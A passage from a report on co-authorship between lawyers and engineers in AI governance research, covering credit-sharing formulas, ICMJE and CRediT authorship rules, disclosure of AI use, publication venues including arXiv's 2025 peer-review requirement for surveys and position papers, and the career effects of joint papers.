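| 2023 proposal: Leung, one of the six leading authors | 4th of 24 | 4.2% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| 2023 proposal: Trager, one of the other 18 | 23rd of 24 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 2024 survey: Reuel, joint lead author | 1st of 33 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
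| 2024 survey: Bucknall, joint lead author | 2nd of 33 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| 2024 survey: Trager, one of the other 31 | 33rd of 33 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

In printed order, Barnhart gets twice as much credit as Leung, who helped write the paper, only because B comes before L. Randomising their order gave Reuel and Bucknall the same chance of first place, so each could expect 18.3 per cent beforehand. After the draw, one gets 24.5 per cent and the other 12.2, unless the evaluator reads the footnote. Trager's 0.7 per cent is the strangest figure, because he is listed last, which probably marks seniority.

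None of these rules takes effort into account. Ginsburg and Miles note that, under equal shares, an author who works as hard on a paper with *n* authors as on a solo paper gains only if the joint paper is worth at least *n* times as much. A lead author of the 2023 proposal who did that much work would need it to be worth 24 solo papers, or about nine under the harmonic rule with ties. Under equal shares, someone who spends a fiftieth of that effort on comments gets the same 1/24 of the credit as a lead author. Equal shares therefore favour people who contribute a little to many large papers over those who organise them.

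A contribution note is more useful than a formula, particularly when the authors come from different fields and cannot judge each other's effort. Ginsburg and Miles imagine a physicist who writes with a poet and has no idea whether the poet's few lines took ten minutes or a month.

### Who should count as an author

Under the contribution note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, detailed feedback or a workshop on the draft could be enough for authorship, but the group thanked another 35 people for their feedback without making them authors. Nobody outside the group can check how much feedback was enough for authorship. The survey raises the same problem because both co-authors and outside experts commented on its grid, and Reuel and colleagues thank a dozen people by name for comments.

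Ginsburg and Miles describe a theory from economics that would explain a low threshold for authorship. As scholars' time becomes more valuable, colleagues who once commented in return for a thank-you begin to expect authorship. Researchers in a new field who want well-known names on their papers can also reward comments with authorship while giving up little credit themselves. If credit is shared equally, adding a twenty-fourth author reduces each of the other 23 authors' shares from 4.3 to 4.2 per cent.

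Medical editors draw a stricter line. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. They contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
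2. They drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A person who only attended a workshop on the 2023 draft might meet the second condition but would struggle to meet the first, because the question and structure already existed. A person whose comment led to a new safeguard or legal argument might meet both. The note lists the 18 people's contributions collectively, so it doesn't show how many would meet both conditions.

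The conditions also protect contributors. ICMJE warns against using the second and third conditions to exclude people, so anyone who made a substantial contribution must get the chance to review and approve the draft. A lead author could not leave a contributor off the list by never sending them the draft. ICMJE also says that large groups should ideally decide who will be an author before the work starts. The organisers of the 2020 paper on trustworthy AI could not have done this, because they learned which expertise they lacked only after the first round of drafting.

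ICMJE recommends acknowledging people who don't meet its authorship criteria and specifying what they did. Raising money, general supervision or proofreading alone does not make someone an author. Because readers may take an acknowledgement as endorsement, ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, thanks Jeremy Howard, but he published his case against it four days later.

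ICMJE's conditions settle who is an author but not what each author did. For that, many scientific journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles:

- conceptualisation, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis and investigation
- resources, data curation, visualisation, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition
- writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it

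One person can hold several CRediT roles, and a journal may record whether they led, shared or supported each one. These roles do not determine who qualifies as an author.

In these terms, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe would be credited with conceptualisation, investigation, project administration and the original draft. Barnhart, Korinek and Whittlestone would be credited with conceptualisation, project administration, and reviewing and editing. The group would have had to assign roles to the other 18 individually, and from that alone readers would have learned which of the engineers and lawyers wrote text and which only commented.

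But the list comes from laboratory science and fits a proposal for regulation badly. It has a role for software but none for interpreting a statute. "Formal analysis" means statistical, mathematical or similar techniques, so a lawyer's work would have to go under "investigation", together with an engineer's experiments. The list also has no role for getting people who disagree to agree on a text, which was much of the work in 2023. Cooper and colleagues used plain sentences to record who ran the experiments on memorised books and who led the legal analysis, which worked better. In a survey with 38 problem areas, a list of who drafted which area would help readers more than either approach.

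### Signing without agreeing

*Frontier AI Regulation* and the survey both carry a no-endorsement clause. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the clause covers all 24 authors, including the three who wrote the text. The survey's clause exempts Reuel and Bucknall, who therefore endorse the whole paper.

A large group can hardly avoid a clause that lets a claim stay in the paper when one author objects. Suppose that each of 24 authors independently has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a particular claim. The probability that all of them accept it is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. With 33 authors, it falls to 18 per cent. Real groups agree more often than this because organisers invite people who broadly agree with them, but requiring unanimity would still remove many of the claims worth arguing about.

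Limited endorsement also avoids overstating each author's expertise. A specialist in secure chips has no basis for endorsing a paragraph on copyright, and it would be misleading to imply that all of the survey's 33 authors had checked every page. Limited endorsement also allows people to sign who otherwise could not, such as employees whose companies have taken no position on licensing.

However, the authors' names still lend a paper weight even when a clause says they may not agree with all of it. Ginsburg and Miles note that one reason to trust a paper with several authors is that each has staked a reputation on it. Under a clause like the one from 2023, none of the 24 authors has staked a reputation on any given sentence. But officials who see Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Gillian Hadfield in the byline will probably assume that both support licensing, and a later author who cites the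 paper as "Anderljung et al." does not reproduce the clause.

The 2023 group still made the compromises that Anderljung acknowledged, despite the clause. People care what appears under their names even when a footnote frees them from endorsing it, because they know few readers look at footnotes. The group therefore made some of the compromises that unanimity would have required, but could not claim to be unanimous.

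The clause is partly compatible with ICMJE's conditions, since someone can approve a text for publication and help to investigate errors in it while disagreeing with one of its proposals. But ICMJE also expects members of large groups to have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of their co-authors' work. An author who withholds agreement because a recommendation goes too far can still meet that standard, but the clause does not distinguish them from one who withholds it without having read the section and so cannot.

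The exemption for the survey's leads is a clear improvement, though it is a lot to expect of two people. Reuel and Bucknall endorse a paper that covers subjects from cryptography to supply chains and includes 101 example questions. On many of those subjects, their endorsement can only mean that they trusted the specialists and found the result coherent. It is still useful, because a critic knows whom to ask.

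The protection also applies where it is less needed. A survey of open problems mostly states that nobody yet knows how to do something, so it matters little which of the 33 authors agree. In a proposal for regulation, who supports it is a large part of the message, but the clause there leaves nobody responsible for the whole text.

Co-authors could print a small table showing which of them support each main recommendation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, with three building blocks and four initial safety standards, would have needed seven rows. The likely objection is that a blank beside someone's name invites questions, particularly from their employer, and that some people would rather not sign at all. An easier compromise would be a statement that every author broadly agrees with the recommendations but need not endorse each one.

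### AI systems as authors

Responsibility also determines whether an AI system can be an author. ICMJE rules out AI authorship because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A language model might draft half a paper and nearly meet the first two conditions for authorship, but it cannot agree to be accountable. Authors should not cite an AI system as an author either.

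Authors may use an AI system if they disclose it. ICMJE recommends that journals ask about AI use at submission, and that authors describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. The human authors remain responsible for everything, including plagiarism in text or images that the system produced. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) gathered its guidance into a new section on the use of AI by authors, reviewers and editors. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) lists this change among the key revisions.

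These recommendations are for medical journals, but computer scientists have adopted similar rules. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of many conferences, decided in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors and that authors must disclose content the tools generate. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked authors in 2025 to describe a language model that was important to their method, but not one used only for editing. A group that moves a paper between venues may therefore have to disclose something it could previously leave out.

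Disclosing AI use is harder for large groups. The person who submits a paper with 33 authors has to answer for all of them, and may not know that one contributor drafted a section with a chatbot. The lead authors would have to ask everyone, preferably when they collect the sections. In AI governance, the name of the system also matters. If an employee of an AI company uses the company's own model to draft a passage on how governments should regulate that company, readers have a reason to know which model it was. A medical journal's rule on writing help was not written with that reason in mind.

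## Where a joint paper can be published

Co-authors from different fields may be used to almost opposite publishing rules. A machine learning researcher expects to send eight or nine anonymous pages to one conference, while a law professor expects to send a signed article of perhaps 60 pages to dozens of journals at once. Many teams used to put off choosing an outlet by first posting a preprint (a paper put online before or without peer review) on arXiv, the free server where AI researchers look for new work. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken surveys and position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results, only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Each of the two main cases in this report is a survey or a position paper.

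### The outlets side by side

ICML and NeurIPS are large machine learning conferences, and both now have a separate track for position papers. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. The conferences FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society) attract social scientists and philosophers as well as engineers. CS&Law is a symposium on computer science and law. The table gives the 2026 rules where the organisers have published them, and otherwise the usual practice of recent years.

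| Outlet | Length | Who decides | Authors' names hidden | Other outlets at the same time | Time to decision | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position track | 9 pages | Mostly machine learning researchers | Yes | No | About 4 months | Machine learning researchers |
| ICML position track | 8 pages | Mostly machine learning researchers | Yes | No | About 3 months | Machine learning researchers |
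| TMLR | No fixed limit | Machine learning researchers | Yes | No | About 2 months, longer for long papers | Machine learning researchers |
| FAccT | About 14 single-column pages | Computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers | Yes | No | About 3 months | Researchers on AI's social effects |
| AIES | About 10 pages | Computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists | Yes | No | 2 to 3 months | Researchers on AI ethics and policy |
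| CS&Law | 8 to 16 printed pages | Computer scientists and legal scholars | Set by each year's call | No | About 3 months | People who work in both fields |
| Student-edited law reviews | Often 20,000 to 30,000 words | Law students | At some reviews | Yes, often dozens | Days to months | Legal scholars, judges, lawyers |
| Policy journals | Often 6,000 to 10,000 words | Academics in the field | Usually | No | Several months to over a year | Policy scholars, some officials |
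| Think-tank reports | No limit | Colleagues and invited readers | No | Up to the publisher | Weeks | Officials, journalists |

The CS&Law lengths come from seven CS&Law papers that *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025) cites as good examples. *SoK* also cites two older law review articles on technology, which are 62 and 124 pages long.

These times are approximate. CU Information Science's *How to Write Scholarly Manuscripts* gives four to eight months for a group of conferences that includes FAccT, but FAccT's recent submission deadlines have been in January, with decisions in spring. A conference also has only one deadline a year, so a team that misses it by a week waits almost twelve months or submits elsewhere. The delay therefore depends heavily on when the paper is finished.

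### Position paper tracks

In 2023, machine learning conferences had no obvious place for a paper proposing how governments should regulate AI, because reviewers looked for new methods or experiments. In *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers*, Hertzmann (2023) argued that conferences should review such papers in a separate track, where authors could offer a point of view or a synthesis as long as they reasoned carefully and cited the relevant work. ICML opened such a track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. In its first call, NeurIPS invited papers on how people might use AI in government, public policy and law, and promised accepted papers the same place in the proceedings as other work.

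According to the 2026 call from NeurIPS, a position paper argues for what should be done, whereas papers in the other tracks generally report what researchers have done. Reviewers still judge novelty, rigour and significance, but they accept a wider range of methods. Authors may submit a paper to only one track, and NeurIPS considers literature reviews unsuitable. In a post about the new criteria, NeurIPS (2026) put more weight on how well authors argue their position and gave the harm AI agents do to society as one possible subject.

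ICML has more specific rules for the form of a position paper. The title must begin with "Position", the abstract must state the position in a sentence, and the introduction must repeat it in bold. ICML also encourages a "Call to Action" that states who should do what. A paper written mainly to get others to adopt its new algorithm belongs in the main track.

These rules suit a regulation proposal quite well but fit poorly with a no-endorsement clause. With 24 authors who need not agree, it is unclear whose position a sentence like "This position paper argues that governments should license frontier models" would state. Reviewers wouldn't notice the problem because they don't see the authors' names, so it would come up only after publication.

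The other difficulty is finding reviewers who can judge the legal half. Most reviewers at these conferences work in machine learning, and they can check a claim about model evaluation much more easily than a claim that a statute gives an agency the power to act on it. NeurIPS (2026) asked for area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, from diverse disciplines. That should help, but an area chair with legal training still depends on reviewers who may have none.

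Both conferences are also trying to limit machine-written submissions. NeurIPS (2026) requires position papers to be "substantially human-written" and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. At ICML, at least one author of every paper must agree to review for the conference, according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*. A joint paper normally has an author who can do this, but a paper written only by lawyers might not.

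### Long articles sent everywhere, short papers sent once

Conferences and law reviews have different rules on simultaneous submission because they rely on different reviewers. A conference asks several volunteer researchers to read each paper closely, so a team that sent one paper to three conferences would use up three sets of reviewers for one publication. Law reviews rely on their own student editors, and authors can submit an article to as many law reviews as they like through a shared platform. A law review that makes an offer typically gives the author a few days or weeks to answer. The author then asks higher-ranked law reviews to decide before the offer expires.

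Suppose a team finishes a 25,000-word article on AI auditing in January 2026. The ICML deadline is 28 January, and the eight-page limit allows roughly 6,000 words, so the team must cut about three-quarters of the text or move it to an appendix. ICML also tells authors to remove acknowledgements and grant numbers and to write about their own earlier work in the third person. The long footnote of thanks that can help an article at a law review would reveal the authors' identities to ICML's reviewers.

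Law reviews select most of their articles in February and March, and again in August. If the team sends them the long article in February, they will be considering the same argument as ICML, which conference rules forbid. If the team waits for ICML's decision at about the end of April, the spring season is over. If ICML rejects the short paper, the natural next step is to submit it to NeurIPS in May, but that decision comes in September, after the August season. The legal article may then have to wait until February 2027, more than a year after the team finished it, unless the team withdraws the short paper.

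Publishing in only one of the two outlets loses readers. Mahari's *Bridging Disciplinary Disconnects* reports on a review of 170 influential papers on legal natural language processing, which builds software for legal texts. Very few cited law review articles or had an author with legal training, and legal academics cited even fewer of the papers. If engineers who work on legal texts rarely read law reviews, an article there is unlikely to reach those who build language models. However, the sample covers tools for legal work, and AI governance researchers may read more law than these authors did.

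Mahari partly blames length. He suggests that lawyers write for technical conferences and workshops, some of which take four-page papers. A lawyer could use those pages to describe a task that needs solving, supply a dataset and ask for solutions. This is a good way to find a technical co-author, but four pages leave no room for the precedents that a full legal argument rests on.

### Two versions of one paper

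Some teams publish both a short conference paper and a full journal article. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann divided the making of generative AI into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the training and use of a model, and asked where copyright questions arise at each. They published a sixteen-page paper with a title ending in "The Short Version" in the 2024 CS&Law proceedings, and the full article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*. A computer scientist can learn from the short paper which technical choices matter to a court, and a lawyer can look up the doctrine in the full article. The short paper's title also shows that a longer version exists, so nobody can accuse the team of passing off one piece of work as two.

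Whether a team can publish its work in both a law review and a conference depends on whether the first version counts as published. Conferences call a paper "archival" if its full text enters the permanent record through the proceedings. ICML and NeurIPS publish archival papers and refuse work that has already appeared in another archival outlet, but they accept work posted as a preprint. ICML requires authors whose submission overlaps substantially with their own published work to cite that work without revealing their identity and to explain the differences in the text. A team that publishes in a law review first must therefore show that the conference paper adds something and is not just a shorter version of the article.

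Publishing the conference paper before the law review article is usually easier than the reverse. Law reviews have no common rule on earlier conference papers, so their editors decide case by case. They generally want an article that has not appeared before, but an eight-page paper leaves most of a long legal analysis unpublished. Authors should still tell the editors about the earlier paper. Many journals of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of FAccT and CS&Law, expect an extended conference paper to contain at least a quarter new material, and a legal version would easily meet that requirement.

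FAccT has also offered a non-archival option, which let authors present their work at the conference, print only an abstract in the proceedings, and publish the full text in a journal. This removes the conflict for a law professor, but a computer scientist on the same team may be left without the conference publication that counts in their field.

Splitting a paper has become riskier since AI tools made extra versions easy to write. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions" in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme. These measures are not aimed at two versions written for two professions, but a team that also prepares a third for a policy journal and a fourth for a workshop will find it harder to explain how its papers differ from thin slicing.

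### CS&Law and the meaning of "and"

CS&Law, founded in 2019, has a narrow scope, although it seems the obvious venue for joint papers. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, and Weitzner, an internet policy specialist at MIT, explain that the "and" in the name is a logical "and", so a paper must belong to both computer science and law. According to the 2026 call, which they quote, a paper should combine "rigorous, technical computer-science reasoning with rigorous legal analysis" and achieve something that neither field could alone.

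Their standard example is police access to encrypted messages. It may be settled law that an officer with a valid warrant can search, and computer scientists already know how to build strong encryption, which companies can lawfully sell. Nobody knows whether a system could let in every officer with a warrant, keep everyone else out and remain affordable. Many experts think it would be extremely difficult, but no one has proved it impossible. A paper that answered the question would suit CS&Law even if it contained no new law or cryptography, because showing whether two known solutions are compatible counts as research there. An ordinary conference in either field might reject it for lack of novelty.

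Another of their examples concerns European data protection law, under which companies that claim to have made personal data anonymous must prevent anyone from "singling out" a person. The law doesn't define the phrase precisely, so Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim wrote a mathematical definition and tested two common techniques against it. Differential privacy always passes, but *k*-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least *k* − 1 others on identifying details, can fail. An official European advisory body had previously said that *k*-anonymity eliminated the risk. Lawyers would have had no reason to doubt that statement, nor mathematicians to check it unless they were interested in the law.

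Feigenbaum and Weitzner leave two large groups of papers to other forums. Computer science applied to law, such as a program that searches judgments, belongs at technical conferences or JURIX, a conference on legal information systems. Legal analysis of a technology belongs in law-and-technology journals or at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. They insist they are not criticizing such work, which already had good outlets when the symposium began.

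Feigenbaum and Weitzner want the field not only to publish papers but also to guide legislators, judges and engineers, and where possible to prove that a system complies with a law or that a law cannot achieve its aim. They admit that the guidance may fail, citing the US Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold a Texas law on online age checks despite technical warnings about privacy. They conclude that researchers will have to stay involved in such debates. They also wrote their paper partly for tenure committees and funders, which helps to explain why they draw the boundary so firmly, because a new field that accepts everything is hard to defend.

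Under this rule, the experiments on memorised books would fit very well, since the legal argument depends on the measurements. *Frontier AI Regulation* is a doubtful case because it has serious legal analysis and draws on technical findings but contains no technical work of its own. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has the opposite weakness, since it describes hundreds of technical problems but does little legal analysis. A paper co-written by lawyers and engineers can therefore still fail to combine legal and technical work in the way the rule requires.

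### arXiv and the peer review it now requires

arXiv never promised to take everything. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears, though they don't referee it. CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), an interview about the server's move from Cornell University to an independent non-profit, describes a system based on trust, in which established authors usually pass and new ones get a closer look. According to *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces and proposals for future research.

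Surveys and position papers had long been outside arXiv's list of accepted types, but moderators let them in when they came from known researchers and seemed useful. That changed when language models made them easy to write. In an announcement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Computer science authors must now include proof of successful peer review when they submit a survey or position paper, and acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough. Other sections may adopt the same practice if they see a similar surge in these submissions. The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

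In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) provided figures that arXiv's announcement lacked. They used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into two groups, one for surveys, reviews and position papers and the other for everything else, then ran two detectors of machine-written text. arXiv was right about the proportions. In 2025 one detector flagged the abstracts of 43.3 per cent of computer science papers in the first group and 23.3 per cent in the second. But the second group is far larger, and they estimate that it contained 26,801 machine-written papers in 2025, against 4,783 in the first.

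These numbers cover any paper with a machine-written abstract, including many that people otherwise wrote themselves. When the researchers ran the detector on the full text of flagged papers, it flagged 59 per cent of the ordinary papers again and 51 per cent of the surveys and position papers. If those shares held for all of 2025, the ratio of ordinary papers to surveys and position papers would rise from 5.6 to about 6.5 to one. The main objection therefore still holds, because most machine-written papers are of a kind that the rule does not cover.

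The rule also falls very unevenly across subjects. These are the shares of papers that Elazar and Antoniak classified as surveys, reviews or position papers:

| Section or topic within computer science | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Safety research (topic) | 59.7% |
| Computers and Society (section) | 49.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence (section) | 15.8% |
| Machine Learning (section) | 5.7% |
| Computer Vision (section) | 2.4% |

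*Frontier AI Regulation* and the survey by Reuel and colleagues both appeared in arXiv's Computers and Society section. Elazar and Antoniak warn that arXiv could "censor" half of that section. This overstates the loss, because arXiv can still post a paper once a journal or conference accepts it, and some of the papers they counted had presumably passed peer review already. The rule delays many papers but permanently excludes only those that are never accepted. The estimate also relies on a classifier to predict how moderators would label each paper, which is uncertain when a paper argues, reviews and measures at once, as many in this section do. Computers and Society also had the highest share of machine-written papers among the ten sections compared, so arXiv had some reason to act there.

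One defence of the rule is that moderators can't judge a survey quickly. The flaws in an experiment may be easy to spot, but a smooth, empty summary looks much like a good one. Nazarovets (2026), in *Review Articles Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, reads the change this way, as a boundary against generic summaries and not a judgement on reviews in general. On this reading, the number of machine-written research papers is irrelevant. The argument would be stronger if arXiv published how many surveys it rejects and why. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions but did not get them.

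Submissions to arXiv kept growing despite the rule. In September 2024 arXiv received 20,569, about twice as many as eight years earlier. By September 2026 the monthly number had nearly doubled again, to 40,363, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Those submissions brought almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limits each submitter in every section to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

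Avasthi (2026), who objects to both rules, says that arXiv is accidentally turning itself into a journal and letting its volunteers' available hours limit how much science appears. She adds that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, which is awkward for someone who writes alone and is unsure whether a moderator will classify a paper as a position paper or a research article. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits, so big collaborations can take turns. A group of 33 authors could in principle submit 66 papers a month.

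Other servers can take some of the refused papers. One of them, SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped taking papers on AI topics in November 2025, apart from some empirical studies of AI in society. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause lasted about three months and gave the moderators time to write a policy. SSRN remains an option, and the Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors a preprint page with a permanent identifier for the papers that arXiv now refuses. These servers make a paper available but don't put it in the daily list of new papers that AI researchers scan.

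### What the two main papers would have to do today

Anderljung and colleagues finished *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. Under the same calendar and today's rules, they would have missed the NeurIPS deadline in May and waited for the next position track, ICML's in late January. They would have had to cut a long report to eight pages, probably by moving the legal precedents and the definition of frontier AI to appendices that reviewers need not read. If ICML had accepted the paper at the end of April, it could have gone on arXiv about ten months late, after both the American executive order and the British summit of autumn 2023.

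A law review might accept a joint paper sooner, but that probably would not help get it into arXiv's computer science section. arXiv asks for proof of peer review, which law reviews' student editors seldom provide. A paper in one of the most respected American law reviews could therefore be ineligible, while an eight-page conference paper would qualify.

The group would most likely publish the report on the GovAI and OpenAI websites on the first day, with a copy on SSRN, as it partly did in 2023. Officials and journalists would read it there. A conference paper could follow for engineers, and a law review article for lawyers. The rule would hardly slow down authors backed by OpenAI and a leading think tank. It would do much more harm to little-known researchers, for whom arXiv was the only place that listed their paper with everyone else's.

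The survey suits TMLR better than NeurIPS, because it takes no positions and NeurIPS does not want literature reviews. TMLR reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would find the paper interesting. They don't require a striking new result, and the journal has no page limit that would rule out covering 38 problem areas. Reuel and colleagues posted the survey on arXiv in July 2024, and TMLR published it in April 2025 after peer review. Today TMLR would have to accept the survey before it could go on arXiv, so arXiv readers would wait those nine months, and arXiv's moderators could still refuse it after acceptance. Reuel could deposit a preprint in Stanford's repository in the meantime.

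A nine-month delay matters for a list of open problems because some entries may be solved or out of date before most readers see them. Small teams that measure something avoid the delay. Rijsbosch and colleagues could still post their paper at once because they tested 50 image generators against the AI Act, which makes it a research paper. Groups with a proposal or a survey now have a reason to add an experiment, even if their argument doesn't need one.

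## What a joint paper is worth to each author's career

A joint paper can help its authors' careers by very different amounts. Suppose five people write a paper on how an outside auditor could check which data a developer used to train a model. A doctoral student in machine learning runs the experiments. A junior law professor works out what a court would accept as proof, and a political scientist interviews officials at the agencies that would order the audits. A think-tank researcher organises the group and drafts the recommendations, and an employee of an AI company explains how training works in practice. The paper is about 14 pages long and lists the student first. The FAccT conference accepts it, and all five add it to their CVs.

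### The doctoral student

Supervisors, hiring committees and company recruiters mostly look for first-author papers at well-known conferences when they assess machine learning students, who have no equivalent of a law school's tenure rules. By that standard, this student has done well. Someone listed nineteenth of 33 authors on a survey would need to explain more about what they contributed.

A student who works across fields may still look unfocused to a university department. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and found tenure-track jobs at American universities. They scored each article from a person's doctoral years by the fields of the journals it cited:

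score = 1 − Σᵢⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of an article's references in field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. An article that divides its references equally between two fields with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.1. If the similarity is 0.2, as it might be for computer science and law, the article scores 0.4. Each person's score is the median of their articles' scores.

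In four of the five broad fields, people with higher breadth scores were less likely to start at a top university. The exception was mathematics and computing, but even there breadth was a disadvantage among people who had trained at top universities and stayed in their field.

The score is based on what people cite, regardless of who their co-authors are. A student who writes alone about copyright and cites law journals can score higher than one who writes with a lawyer and cites only computer scientists. Zheng and colleagues also excluded every paper with more than ten authors, so neither *Frontier AI Regulation* nor the survey by Reuel and colleagues would have counted.

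A joint paper also takes time that the student could spend on other papers. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, summarises a study of about 900 scientists and their 30,000 articles that used a very similar score. A score 0.1 higher was associated with about 7.7 per cent fewer articles over a career and 6.9 per cent more citations. Interdisciplinary papers spent no longer under review, although Leahey and her co-authors had suspected that reviewers were holding the work back. In a small survey, interdisciplinary teams reported problems before that stage, with more difficulty generating ideas and less clear communication. Output fell less for people who wrote with the same partners again, so the student's second paper with this group should take less time from other work than the first.

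Leahey also found that scientists who wrote separate papers on distinct topics published more. A student worried about output could write one paper for engineers and another for policy researchers, though neither would answer a question that needs both fields.

The most worrying evidence comes from biomedicine. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) studied 154,021 people with doctorates in biomedical fields. Among the 1 per cent whose early work was most interdisciplinary, half had stopped publishing after about eight years. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Some may have left for good jobs outside universities, which would be a normal career move for a machine learning student rather than a failure.

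These departures make it harder to interpret a more encouraging finding by Zheng and colleagues, that new professors with broader doctoral work published more over the following decade. In biology and health, a breadth score 0.1 higher was associated with 0.74 more publications ten years after the doctorate at the top tenth of universities, and 0.28 more elsewhere. They conclude that top universities may be missing out on productive people. But if those universities demand more of interdisciplinary candidates, the few they hire will be unusually good and will publish more even if breadth does nothing for output. The data cannot separate the two explanations because they include only people who got faculty jobs.

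### The junior law professor

Law schools have a reputation for discounting joint work. In *Joining Forces*, George and Guthrie (2002) wrote that schools gave "only token credit" for it, often half or less, although most authors thought a joint article took much more than half the time of a solo one. They cited no source for either claim, so both are best read as two law professors' description of their own profession.

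In a letter published by Leiter Reports (2004), a correspondent complained that many people involved in hiring frowned on candidates with co-authored articles. Above the Law's *Does Tenure Hurt Students* (2013) reprints part of a list by the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen of ways to increase the risk of being refused tenure, the second of which is "Co-author too much". An anonymous former law school administrator, also writing in Above the Law, rejects what he calls the conventional wisdom of waiting until after tenure to co-author. But he has sat through discussions with colleagues who would credit a joint article only if they could tell which part the candidate had written.

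None of these people counted decisions, and experiences clearly varied. In *Co Authoring in Legal Academia*, on Credit Slips, the law professor Mitu Gulati says that co-authoring saved his career, because his senior colleagues at UCLA did not care whether he ever wrote anything alone. He had heard rumours of schools that discounted joint work or refused to count it, and he thinks things have changed since. George and Guthrie included him in a list of 13 prominent junior scholars who often wrote with others. Gulati had co-authored 88 per cent of his articles, and Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the paper on memorised books, had co-authored 49 per cent. Because George and Guthrie picked people who were already doing well, their list shows that joint work could be compatible with success, but not how many others it held back.

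Chilton reports in *Rethinking Law School Tenure Standards* that about 95 per cent of law professors get tenure, so any harm that joint work does to a legal career probably comes mostly at hiring, or through the articles that cautious people decide not to write.

Some law schools now put their promotion and tenure rules in writing, including the University of Washington School of Law (*Policies for Reappointment, Promotion, and Tenure of Faculty*, 2026), Lewis & Clark Law School (*Promotion and Tenure Reviews*, amended in 2025), and the University of Kansas School of Law (*School of Law Criteria and Procedures for Promotion and Tenure*).

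| School | Publications needed for tenure | Joint work | Policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The equivalent of three substantial law review articles | "Valued", but candidates must document their own contribution | Influence on policy counts as impact, but committee reports cannot replace the three articles |
| Lewis & Clark | The equivalent of at least two articles | Counts if candidates can show their contribution; the school also asks co-authors to estimate it | White papers and testimony to legislatures can supplement articles but not replace them |
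| Kansas | A substantial and continuing pattern of high-quality work | "Common and encouraged"; separating the contributions may be impossible | Work may propose legal reform, and publications may take any form |

None of the three schools sets a fixed discount for joint work. If committees follow the rules, this is a clear improvement on token credit. But three schools are too few to generalize from, and a committee can still quietly prefer solo articles.

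The audit paper's length may be a bigger problem for the law professor than its number of authors. Washington expects a substantial article to be long enough to explore its topic fully, and does not accept short essays in its place. The paper is fourteen pages long and the professor wrote four of them, so it would probably not count as one of the three substantial articles. Lewis & Clark accepts peer-reviewed journals in other disciplines, but FAccT is a conference, so a committee would have to decide whether its papers are equivalent. Lewis & Clark also lets candidates combine several shorter works into the equivalent of one article. The safest course at either school is to write a full-length legal article as well.

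The professor also has to prove who did what. Lewis & Clark Law School asks co-authors to estimate the "nature, extent, and proportion" of the candidate's contribution. Four people can answer that question about the audit paper, but for a survey with 33 authors the school would have to ask 32, most of whom would have little idea what the candidate did. A published contribution note is better evidence, because the authors agreed on it before anyone's tenure depended on it. It would not satisfy a committee that wants percentages, though the Kansas rules suggest that they may not exist.

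### Law students who help

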